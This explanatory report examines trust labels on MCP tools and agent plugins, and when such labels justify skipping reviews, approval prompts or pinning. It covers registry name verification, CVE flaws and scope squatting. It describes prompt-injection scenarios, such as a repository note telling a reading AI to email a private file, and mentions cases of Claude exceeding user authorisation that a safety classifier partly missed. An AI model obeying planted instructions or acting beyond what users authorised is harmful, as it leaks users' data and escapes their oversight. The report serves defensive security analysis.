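# Trust labels on AI tools as a reason to skip safety checks

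## Tools for AI agents, trust labels and safety checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to programs, called tools, that let it act. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to open files, search a database or send a message. The people who use an agent have seldom written its tools themselves, so tools come with trust labels, such as "official", "verified" or "community", that indicate their origin or standing. These labels help a person or a program decide how far to trust a tool that neither has inspected. They also affect whether anyone inspects it at all. A product may drop the approval prompt for a tool with a good label, and a user may not read the code. Whether it is sensible to skip these checks depends on what the label is evidence of.

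Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application, and it may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. In this report, "client" means the AI application that connects to MCP servers and calls their tools for the model. The specification calls that application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard in its field. Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the adopters, and TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* repeats the list. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a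 billion monthly downloads of the main kits for building with it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) puts the number of public servers at more than ten thousand, most of them written by independent developers and research teams, and others by companies for their own products.

### From installation to result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to read a code repository and email a summary to a colleague. The agent needs one tool to read repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and another to send mail. GitHub publishes an MCP server for the first job, but suppose the MCP server for sending mail comes from a stranger.

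The developer finds both in a registry, a public catalogue of tools. Someone can already do a safety check before installation by reviewing the code or running a scanner over it.

For the next step, installation, GitHub lets users connect to a copy of the server that it hosts or run one locally. Running one locally means executing a command, after which the server has the same privileges on the machine as the client, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns. Some clients let users run this command with a single click on a link, which made it easy to hide a harmful command behind the link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that the protocol has since adopted, therefore requires such clients to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. The proposal acknowledges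 that users may still approve a malicious command.

The server then needs authority to read the repository. The developer either signs in to GitHub or supplies a personal access token, a string that GitHub accepts in place of the user's password. This step is the natural place to limit permissions. GitHub (2026) advises granting a token only the permissions it needs, and describes a read-only mode that leaves out every tool able to change anything, even one the user has asked for by name. Users can also pick single tools. Without that option, someone who only needs to read files and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) would have to load groups containing 27 tools, according to GitHub (2025). Unlike a prompt, a permission limit keeps working when nobody is paying attention.

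The client then asks each server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. According to the overview of the Model Context Protocol, the client merges the lists from all connected servers and makes the result available to the model. The descriptions go into the model's context, the text it uses to decide what to do next, so a stranger's description of a mail tool sits in the same context as the developer's request. A client can scan these descriptions or compare them with the ones the user approved earlier.

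The model picks a file-reading tool from the list and fills in the repository and path. The client intercepts the call and can ask the user for approval before sending it. The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) recommended that a human always be able to refuse a call. The protocol's current tool rules keep that recommendation and add that clients should show the inputs before sending them, so that the user can see what data would be sent out. An earlier overview of the protocol went further and required explicit consent before any tool runs, but it also stated that the protocol cannot enforce this, so enforcement is left to the makers of each client.

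If the call goes ahead, the server carries it out with the developer's credentials, so GitHub receives what looks like a request from the developer. The file's contents return through the client to the model's context. The client can validate the result first, and can log the call for later monitoring.

The returned file can also carry a prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. This works because models follow instructions anywhere in their input and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones planted in a web page, an email or a file. A tool's description can carry such text too.

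Finally, the model writes its summary and calls the mail tool. A prompt at this point can show the recipient and the message, and it is a person's last chance to stop the message from being sent. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that neither server should see the whole conversation or look into the other. But the model can still pass a secret between them, because it has one server's output in its context when it writes the input to the other.

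### The labels in use

"Official vendor" means that the company behind a service also publishes the tool that connects to it, as GitHub does. Some catalogues back this with a badge. Docker, whose catalogue of packaged software includes MCP servers, awards its Verified Publisher badge after its staff confirm a publisher's identity. In its announcement, Docker (2026) also tells developers to review the particular item they download, verify its signatures and check it for known vulnerabilities, so it does not offer the badge as a substitute for those checks.

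A "registry-verified" label confirms only a tool's publisher. In the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, each server's name begins with a namespace that identifies the publisher, and only the owner of the matching GitHub account or internet domain can publish under it. The registry leaves code scanning to others.

A "signed" tool carries a cryptographic signature that lets anyone confirm the file is the one the signer released. It may also come with an attestation, which is a signed statement that a specific build process made the file from specific source code. Docker supplies both for the servers it builds itself.

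"Popular" usually means having many downloads or GitHub stars. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found that stars were a poor proxy for safety.

A "self-hosted" server runs on machines that the user or the user's employer controls. People treat both self-hosting and hosting by a provider as points in a server's favour. The NSA sheet advises organisations to run servers locally when they can, while GitHub urges users to move from a local copy of its server to the hosted version because GitHub then applies the updates and handles the credentials.

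"Community" is the vaguest of these labels. Docker's catalogue once used "community-built" for any server whose developers had packaged it themselves, whoever they were. In the scheme Docker introduced in December 2025, the community label marks servers that the community maintains, as opposed to those from a "known publisher" (Docker, 2025). A large company that packaged its own server could therefore have it classed as community-built under the old scheme and as coming from a known publisher under the new one, even if the server had not changed.

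Tools with none of these marks are unknown, though many are harmless. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that registries lacked effective vetting and that attackers could publish servers impersonating legitimate ones, so a familiar name does not count as a trust label. The name a server reports for itself does not count either. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, clients should not rely on it even to tell two servers apart.

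### Five claims

Behind these labels lie five different claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from hearing one and believing another.

1. **Origin:** a particular person or company published the tool.
2. **Integrity:** the file the user runs is the one the publisher released, unaltered.
3. **Review:** someone examined the tool before it reached the user.
4. **Location:** the server runs on a particular machine, under a particular operator's control.
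5. **Behaviour:** in use, the tool will do what the user wants and nothing harmful.

Vendor badges and verified names support the claim of origin. Signatures support the claim of integrity, and also of origin if you know whose key made them. "Self-hosted" describes location. Popularity supports none of the five claims directly, but people treat it as a loose stand-in for review, assuming that with so many users, somebody must have checked.

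How thorough a review is varies widely. At Docker, AI systems examine every proposed update to a catalogued server, and humans make the final judgement. Docker treats the AI reviewers as untrusted too and blocks their access to secrets and the internet, because a comment in the code under review could contain a prompt injection.

The annotations that a server's author can attach to a tool do address behaviour directly, for instance by stating that the tool is read-only or that its changes are not destructive. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that nothing stops an author from marking a tool read-only and having it delete files. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client might then skip the confirmation for a tool marked read-only by such a server. It would be relying on a claim about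 behaviour because of whatever made it trust the server, which will often be a claim about origin.

The first four claims can all be true while the fifth is false. In the developer's case, GitHub did publish the repository server, the signature is valid, a security team has read the code, and the program runs on the developer's laptop. But an outsider has left a note in the repository asking any AI model that reads it to include a private file in the summary. The server fetches the note, as it is designed to do with files in the repository. If the model complies, the private file is sent out by email even though the server's code works correctly.

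The server worked correctly and the model did not, but the user wanted to know whether it was safe to connect the tool. The March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol maintainers gives the example of a tool that searches email, which may or may not be dangerous depending on what other tools the agent has. They use a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who observed that data theft becomes possible once an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The developer's agent has all three as soon as its token covers a private repository. No label on either server could show this, because it depends on the two servers together. The Model Context Protocol security guidance also lists bugs in legitimate servers, which can do harm without an attacker, among the causes of irrecoverable data loss.

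What a tool contains or advertises can also change while its name stays the same, which is called drift. Kraishan found that, of the 8,900 servers in the official registry with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers. According to the NSA sheet, a server that a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities without a new request for consent.

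The standard remedy is pinning, which fixes a tool to one exact version or file so that it cannot change unnoticed. A version name is a weak pin because a publisher can attach the same name to different code. Docker pins to a fingerprint computed from the code, so any change to the code changes the fingerprint. Pinning does not remove existing flaws, and it blocks fixes until someone updates the pin. Users cannot pin a tool that runs on someone else's server, because they don't have the file.

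### When a label would be enough

Trust labels still have some value, since a company with a reputation to protect is presumably less likely than an anonymous account to ship malware. Checks also have drawbacks. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated part of the machine. Whether a label is good enough evidence to skip a particular check, if it ever is, will depend on what that check is meant to catch.

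| Check | When it can happen | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Before installation and at each update | Malicious or careless code, if the reader is skilled |
| Code scan | Before installation and at each update | Known vulnerabilities and suspicious patterns |
| Permission limit | At sign-in, and in how the server runs | Nothing as such; it caps the damage from any cause |
| Approval prompt | At installation and before a call | A command or call the user did not intend |
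| Monitor | During and after calls | Unusual results or traffic, sometimes too late |

Leaving out a check is reasonable when *p* × *d* × *H* is smaller than *c*, where *p* is the probability, given the label, of the failure the check exists to catch; *d* is the proportion of such failures it would stop; *H* is the harm from one failure; and *c* is the burden of making the check. (For a permission limit, *d* is the share of the harm that it prevents.) Nobody has good values for all of these, but the formula is still useful because a label mainly affects *p*, and only for failures that its claim bears on. A valid signature makes it very unlikely that someone swapped the file after release, so a user who has verified one gains little by comparing the file by hand with the publisher's copy. The signature doesn't change the probability that the repository contains a hostile note, so it gives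 no reason to drop the confirmation prompt before the agent sends mail.

The chance that the label is false or out of date raises *p* again. It also rises once products drop a check for tools with a certain label, because attackers then have a reason to obtain that label. An estimate of *p* made before the check was dropped will therefore be too low.

As of March 2026, most clients still trusted a server because the user had installed it, and they made no finer distinctions, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers.

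## How AI products use trust labels to reduce checks

Several products let people install a server and also exempt it from later approval requests. One is OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. It can connect a model to any MCP server on the public internet, and a setting called `require_approval` controls whether the model needs approval to call the server's tools. By default, OpenAI requests approval from the developer's program before sending any data to the server. The program must send back an approval for each call, but whether a person sees the request depends on how the developer built the program. The developer can turn off approvals for every tool on the server by setting `require_approval` to "never", or turn them off only for listed tools.

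The first example in OpenAI's guide uses the "never" setting for a server that offers OpenAI's own documentation. This is a very safe case because the tools only read public material and the server needs no sign-in, so the agent gives it no credentials. OpenAI justifies the exemption on the grounds that the query is public, and tells developers to use approvals when sharing sensitive data. If a developer copies the setting into a program that also handles customer records, the server is still official, but that reason for exempting it no longer applies.

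OpenAI recommends official servers hosted by the service's own provider. For example, it prefers the payment company Stripe's own server to a Stripe server run by a third party. OpenAI also states that it has not verified remote servers, so developers have to decide which ones are official. They can check who owns a server's domain, which is also one way the official registry verifies names. Developers who have gained confidence in a server can then skip approvals to save time. OpenAI gives no test for when that confidence is justified, and it warns in the same guide that servers may change their tools' behaviour unexpectedly.

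OpenAI also advises requiring approval for sensitive actions, whoever runs the server. It describes a web page containing instructions for a model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a web link. Fetching the link discloses the address, even if the records tool is read-only. OpenAI recommends splitting the work into two requests, one with access only to web search and the other only to the records. This works equally well with official and unofficial tools.

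OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool*, whose examples mostly use the older model GPT-4.1, is less strict about approvals. One example turns them off for two servers. The first belongs to the shoe company Allbirds and includes a tool that changes a shopping cart. The second, GitMCP, is a third-party server for reading code documentation that also includes a tool for fetching general web content. A mistake with a shopping cart does little harm, but developers copy examples into programs where mistakes can do more.

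### How one decision controls later prompts

OpenAI's setting is a direct exemption. The Model Context Protocol (2025) also allows an indirect one, because clients may rely on a tool's annotations once they trust its server. The documentation for the protocol's C# programming kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

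Four behavioural annotations indicate whether a tool changes anything, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a tool's author leaves one out, the protocol defaults to the riskier value, though clients vary in how strictly they apply this. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the most common use of annotations is deciding when to ask for confirmation.

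Suppose a user installs a calendar server and marks it as trusted. The client then relies on the server's annotations to decide when to ask for approval. It reads events without asking because the server's author marked that tool read-only, and it asks before deleting one because the author marked that tool destructive. If the author adds another tool months later and marks it read-only, the client runs that one without asking too, although the user has never heard of it. The user's single decision to trust the server therefore lets its author decide which later calls the user sees.

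Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it knew it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. As a compromise, the protocol eventually called every annotation a hint and left each client to decide how much weight to give it. Each client also decides how a server becomes trusted, so the problem shifts to that decision.

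Even an accurate read-only annotation covers less than a user may assume. A tool that only reads can still bring hostile text into the model's context, and OpenAI's example shows that fetching a link can send data out. The annotation about the outside world is relevant to these risks, but as of March 2026 no client showed annotations in its approval prompts. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

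### Who grants trust, and on what basis

Other companies' arrangements differ in who makes the decision and in what anyone examined first.

| Label or setting | Who assigns it | What they examined | Check it removes | When the tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, `require_approval` | The developer | Up to the developer | Approval before calls | Exemption stays until the developer edits it |
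| Anthropic's connector directory | Anthropic assigns the label; the author annotates the tools | Policy scan; a functional test for "Verified" | Confirmation of calls to read-only tools, through the annotation | Anthropic conducts ongoing reviews |
| Gemini CLI, `trust` | The user | Up to the user | Every confirmation for that server | Exemption stays with the configured server |
| VS Code, server trust | The user | Up to the user | The trust question at later starts | The user can reset trust |
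| Docker, publisher level | Docker | The publisher's standing; Docker reviews the code at either level | None | Docker reviews changes to the servers it builds |

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line AI agent. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* describes a `trust` option, off by default, that removes all confirmations for one server. A user can get much the same result by choosing to always allow the server when a confirmation appears. Google advises using `trust` only for servers that the user completely controls. Taken literally, this excludes the official servers that OpenAI recommends, because the vendor controls those. Google's standard has the advantage of covering later changes, since nobody else can alter a server that the user controls, but it doesn't cover hostile text that the server fetches.

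Gemini CLI also asks users whether they trust a folder. It connects to no MCP servers in an untrusted folder, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Before the user decides, the dialog lists the servers, skills and other settings it found in the folder, and trusting the folder enables them all. Google's command for adding a server writes to the project's settings by default and can turn on `trust` in the same step. Someone who opens a colleague's project and trusts the folder may therefore also be accepting the colleague's decision to drop confirmations. Separately, Gemini CLI withholds passwords and access tokens stored in the user's environment from a server unless the user explicitly passes them on.

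VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, prompts users to confirm that they trust an MCP server when it first starts. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* recommends reviewing the publisher and the configuration before doing so. The developer blog den.dev reported in July 2025 that the installation dialog had begun to show the exact command about to run. However, Aescut, which publishes its own MCP server, notes that VS Code does not show the trust prompt if the user starts the server directly from its configuration file.

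Microsoft also gives sandboxing as a reason for dropping prompts. Its *Extending agents with MCP servers* describes running Playwright, a server for controlling a web browser, in a sandbox so that the agent can move between pages without asking at every step. The sandbox limits what the server can do to the user's machine, whoever wrote it, but wouldn't stop the agent from doing something unwanted in a web account it was signed in to.

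Anthropic labels the connectors in its directory (MCP servers that users can add to its AI model, Claude) as "Community" or "Verified". It automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policy and lists it as "Community" by default. It may then escalate connectors that seem highly useful to a slower review, in which reviewers run a functional test of every tool, and these can become "Verified". Because Anthropic selects connectors for this review by usefulness, a dangerous connector that few people want might never receive it.

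Neither the Verified nor the Community label changes how a connector's tools run. Claude can skip the confirmation prompt for tools that the connector's author has annotated as read-only, but it always asks before using destructive ones. Anthropic requires authors to annotate every tool and to put reading and writing in separate tools, so that one read-only annotation can't cover both. Anthropic says missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. It also requires accurate descriptions, but it mentions functional tests only for Verified connectors. A user of a Community connector may therefore lose a prompt because of an annotation that only a scanner has examined. In the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, and warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose them to prompt injection.

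Docker's "known publisher" and "community" icons show a server's origin and don't turn off any checks. Docker reviews the code in both cases, though a user who sees the "known publisher" icon may well skip their own review. Docker differs from the other products in how it handles changes. Every night, an automated process looks for newer code for each server that Docker builds. If it finds any, it proposes moving the pin to that code, which triggers the AI review described earlier. A critical finding blocks the update, while high and medium findings produce only a warning.

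When Docker described this system in December 2025, its staff were still reading the reports, and the reviewers had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. Docker planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. The icon would then stay the same although people would review fewer updates, so a label can become outdated even when the tool has not changed.

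The exemptions in OpenAI's API and Gemini CLI apply to a server or a tool's name, and they remain in force when the code behind that name changes. In OpenAI's API, exempting one named tool keeps the approval prompt for any tool the server adds later, while exempting the whole server removes it. The code editor Cursor had a similar approval flaw. Changes are common enough in the official registry that granting a permanent exemption means making a decision about future versions as well as the current one.

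### Approval by habit

The argument for skipping approval prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default in which Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and terminal command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

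The 97% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some dialogs. But people can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how often users notice danger. The 97% also excludes commands that users had already exempted, and it comes from one coding tool, where prompts may appear far more often than requests to trust a new server.

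An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Most testers approved the command, although they could read it in the prompt, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through fifty prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose.

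In the formula given earlier, habit lowers *d*, the share of failures that a prompt would stop. If *d* is 13.6%, removing the prompt lets through roughly one failure in seven that it would have stopped. An advocate of trust labels could reply that exempting good tools would leave fewer prompts, so users would read the rest more carefully. The experiment supports this only modestly, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

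People who tire of prompts also tend to turn them off altogether, so a company that requires a prompt for every tool call may end up with users who see no prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some terminal commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

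Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved and missed 6 that a tester had refused. Anthropic ran or paid for most of this research and has an interest in the result, because users let Claude work for longer when it prompts them less often.

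Results from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

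Auto mode also treats trust differently from the settings described above. Calls to external tools normally go to the classifier, whoever published them. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and users can add their company's own domains and services. Anthropic also sets aside a user's broadest standing permissions in this mode, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules still apply first, so the classifier doesn't check calls to a specific tool the user has permanently allowed.

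## The official MCP Registry and ClawHub: how names are verified

OpenAI advises developers to prefer a vendor's own server, but leaves them to work out which server that is. The official MCP Registry can help, because publishers have to prove they control an account or domain before using its name there. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the project began in February 2025, when the protocol's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, asked two other teams to help build a central catalogue. The registry opened as a preview that September, and its maintainers still call it a preview and warn that they may reset its data.

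The MCP Registry stores only metadata about each server, such as its name, a description, where to find the program and how to start it. The program sits in a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or runs on a remote machine. Anyone who relies on a name in the MCP Registry therefore depends on two links, one from the publisher to the name and another from the name to the program. The MCP Registry checks the first link much more consistently than the second.

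### From the publisher to the name

Suppose the stranger who wrote the mail server in the earlier example has the GitHub username "alice" and wants to list the server in the official MCP Registry. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* sets out the steps for a program on npm. Alice adds the server's registry name, `io.github.alice/mail`, to her package and publishes the package on npm. She then writes a metadata file, logs in to the registry and submits the file. The registry's software compares the name in the file with the name in the package and with the namespace she logged in for. If they match, it publishes the entry without anyone reviewing it.

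In the official MCP Registry, a publisher's login determines their namespace. The Model Context Protocol authentication guide describes three login methods. In the simplest, a publisher with the GitHub username `alice` signs in to GitHub and can then use any name that begins with `io.github.alice/`.

The other two methods are for publishers with their own domain, and both use a pair of cryptographic keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and puts the public key somewhere only the domain's owner should be able to change, either in a record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, or in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. The login tool signs a message with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. Whoever controls example.com can then publish under `com.example/`, which is the domain written backwards. When the key is in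 a website file, the registry does not follow redirects to fetch it, so the file must be on the domain's own site.

These are good proofs of control, but control of an account reveals little about its owner's identity. The name `io.github.alice/mail` shows that the owner of one GitHub account published the server, but not who Alice is or whether she writes careful code. A domain is more informative if the reader already knows which company owns it.

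The proofs don't prevent lookalike names either. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, from a security company that lists its own server in the registry, points out that typosquatting (registering a name that people will mistake for a better-known one) is still possible. An account called "a1ice" would pass the GitHub check as easily as "alice", and the registry would correctly identify the publisher in both cases, so the check helps only users who know the correct spelling and look for it.

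A proof also applies only at the time of login. If a company let its domain expire, the next buyer could publish a new key and log in for the same namespace. Old keys create a smaller problem of the same kind, because the registry tries every valid key in a domain's DNS records. Publishers should therefore delete the records of retired keys.

### From the name to the program

How the registry links a name to a program depends on where the program is. Model Context Protocol gives the rules for packages in *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* and covers remote servers on a separate page.

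| Where the program is | What the registry requires | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| npm | A field in the package contains the server's name | Someone able to publish the package accepted the link |
| PyPI, or NuGet for Microsoft's .NET | The package's README contains the name, possibly in a hidden comment | The same |
| Container image | A label inside the image contains the name | Someone able to build the image accepted the link |
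| MCPB bundle, a single file on GitHub or GitLab | The web address contains "mcp", and the entry includes a fingerprint of the file | The file is the one the entry describes, once a client has compared them |
| Remote server | A public web address | Nothing about who runs the server |

For the first three kinds, the entry points to the package and the package points back. The second pointer prevents Alice from listing a well-known company's package under her own name. Together, the pointers show that whoever controls the name and whoever controls the package are the same person or are cooperating. They don't show that the package was built from the public source code linked in the entry, because Alice fills in that link herself and the registry doesn't check her code.

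MCPB bundles have a fingerprint instead of the pointer back to the registry entry that other package types use. The registry requires the fingerprint but leaves clients to check it against the file before installation. A match is evidence that the file has not been altered, but much weaker evidence of where it came from, because anyone can download a public file and compute its fingerprint.

For remote servers, the registry verifies only the name. A publisher who controls example.com can list a server under `com.example/` that runs on a different domain. Several publishers can also list the same web address, and the maintainers tell readers not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address. They also suggest that publishers who run a server on their own domain log in with that domain, so that users can see that the name and the address match. A client could check for this match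 automatically.

The gap matters for users of OpenAI's API, which connects only to remote servers. A developer who finds a well-known company's server through the registry should check that the server's address belongs to that company, because the verified name on the entry may belong to someone else who listed the same address.

### What the registry leaves to others

The maintainers leave code scanning to the package registries, which hold the software, and to downstream catalogues, which copy the MCP Registry's entries and can add ratings or checks. A remote server has no package to scan, so only a downstream catalogue could scan its code, and the catalogue's operator may not have that code.

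The Model Context Protocol moderation policy describes the registry as "quite permissive" and tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, though they acknowledge that some of this may remain online. They keep servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities, so a server with a known vulnerability can be listed under a correctly verified name. The policy does not list misleading names as grounds for removal.

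The maintainers want clients to use downstream catalogues, whose operators can decide what to leave out, rather than read the registry directly. This makes the policy less alarming than it would be for an app store. GitHub runs one such catalogue, and its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list a server in the official registry first and then email GitHub to ask for it to be added. Docker, as described earlier, reviews the code of the servers in its catalogue. There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, since one body can check names for everyone while operators with different users apply different standards to the code.

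The registry is public, and others describe it differently. SafeDep explains how a client can fetch an entry with a single web request. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, calls the registry "like an app store for MCP servers". Someone who takes that comparison seriously will assume that somebody has reviewed the listed servers, and will read "listed in the official registry" as a claim about review when it is mostly a claim about origin.

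Removal also depends on downstream catalogues. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally set its status to "deleted" and leave its metadata accessible. The Model Context Protocol guide for catalogue operators says this status usually means the server broke the moderation policy, and suggests that operators may prefer to drop it. The maintainers expect catalogues to collect new data perhaps once an hour. A catalogue that copies entries but ignores later status changes would keep offering a server that the registry had removed as malware.

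### Members, owners and tokens

Many companies and projects publish through a GitHub organisation, which is a shared account. The registry once let any member publish under the organisation's name, so a name such as `io.github.example-company/` could have come from any of them. Members could also overwrite servers that colleagues had published. Glama's *Publishing to MCP Registry*, a copy of one project's instructions, still requires only public membership of the project's organisation.

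The registry now checks the member's role and grants the organisation's namespace only to the organisation's owners. The label looks the same, but it is now better evidence that the organisation approved the server.

The new rule can still fail because of how organisations publish. The registry's interactive GitHub login currently cannot give anyone an organisation's namespace, because GitHub does not let that kind of login read memberships. Organisations have to publish through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, or with a personal access token. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to automated publishing, if an owner stores such a token as an ordinary secret in a repository, everyone who can write to that repository can use it. The token covers every server under the organisation's name, including those from other repositories, so people who are not owners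 can again publish under that name.

The maintainers recommend storing the token where only reviewed code can reach it and, above all, having a person approve each publication. Users may treat an organisation's name as a reason to skip an approval prompt, but the name is most reliable when someone at the organisation has approved the release.

A flaw disclosed in May 2026 affected namespaces more directly. A GitHub login token meant for one running copy of the registry's software also worked on other copies. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), an attacker who controlled one copy could use this to gain a victim's right to publish on another. The resulting entry would have carried the victim's name, so readers could not have told from the name that someone else had published it. GitLab's record refers readers to version 1.7.6 of the software.

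### A skipped check on container images

Another flaw that month, CVE-2026-45781, affected the link between a server's name and its program for container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) The registry is supposed to fetch each image's details from its hosting site and confirm that the label inside contains the server's name.

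The registry made these requests anonymously. Docker Hub, a major host of images, allows only 100 anonymous requests from one network address every six hours, so all publishers shared this limit. Once the registry reached it, Docker Hub returned a "too many requests" error. The registry then logged that it was skipping the check and accepted the entry. During these periods, a publisher could list an image that belonged to someone else.

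GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026), a copy of the full advisory, includes the code and a comment in which the programmer explains the decision to skip the check. The programmer put user experience ahead of strict validation at busy times, to avoid blocking publishers. For every other kind of package, the software rejected the entry if the host failed to give a proper answer.

An attacker could use up the allowance deliberately, but it also ran out without an attack. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) notes that Docker Hub routinely turned away busy addresses during normal traffic, and that the registry silently skipped the check when this happened. The registry would therefore have accepted honest publishers' images unchecked too. Ryan Vonbrubeck, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it on a local copy of the software with a simulated image host, not on the live registry.

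Vonbrubeck rated the severity as medium. He argued that clients show an image's name next to the publisher's namespace, so a false entry could make an attacker's server look like it came from a reputable company. The maintainers settled on a score of 3.5 out of 10, which counts as low. They reasoned that an attacker could publish only under the attacker's own namespace and could not alter the image, so a user who installed it would get the genuine program. Version 1.7.9 fixed the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected.

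The low score seems fair as a measure of direct damage. But the maintainers' reasoning doesn't cover the whole entry, which also specifies the arguments and settings a client uses to start the program. In a false entry, the attacker would choose these. An attacker who published their own image could do far more damage, but users might read the command less carefully if they recognised the image in it.

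The flaw also made the label less useful to readers, which a severity score does not measure. An entry that had skipped the check looked the same as one that had passed it, since only the registry's log recorded the difference. Correcting the software prevents new unverified entries, but those accepted earlier remain unverified unless someone checks them. Vonbrubeck had suggested that if the maintainers wanted to keep accepting entries at busy times, they should at least queue them for a later check, which would have spared publishers the wait.

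The maintainers treated the registry's failure to confirm that a publisher controlled a container image as a vulnerability and fixed it. Oddly, the registry never confirms that publishers control the remote servers they list, and the documentation presents this as normal. Yet users of remote servers have less protection, because the operator can change the program at any time.

### ClawHub's official scopes

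ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs skills and plugins written by other people. According to HEAL Security, it lists more than 1,500 plugins, some of which also work in coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. A plugin's name can begin with a scope, such as `@openclaw/`, which is meant to identify the publisher the way a namespace does in the MCP Registry. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* states that only the owner with the matching name may publish under a scope.

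In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins that broke this rule. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they used ClawHub's own official scopes, `@openclaw` and `@clawhub`, but belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub had not enforced scope ownership for every plugin already published. This suggests that ClawHub applied the rule to newer plugins but not to all older ones.

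Help Net Security points out that an official-looking scope is a risk even when the code behind it isn't malicious. VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* adds that ClawHub plugins can run with real privileges inside an agent's environment. Press reports call the plugins impersonators, but some developers may have used the prefix only to show that a plugin was made for OpenClaw. Either way, a user who saw `@openclaw/` would reasonably think that OpenClaw had published the plugin and might install it without reading the code. The actual owner, unknown to the user, could then add something harmful in an update.

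ClawHub changed the registry after Manifold disclosed the problem, according to Help Net Security. Its documentation describes a process for name disputes.

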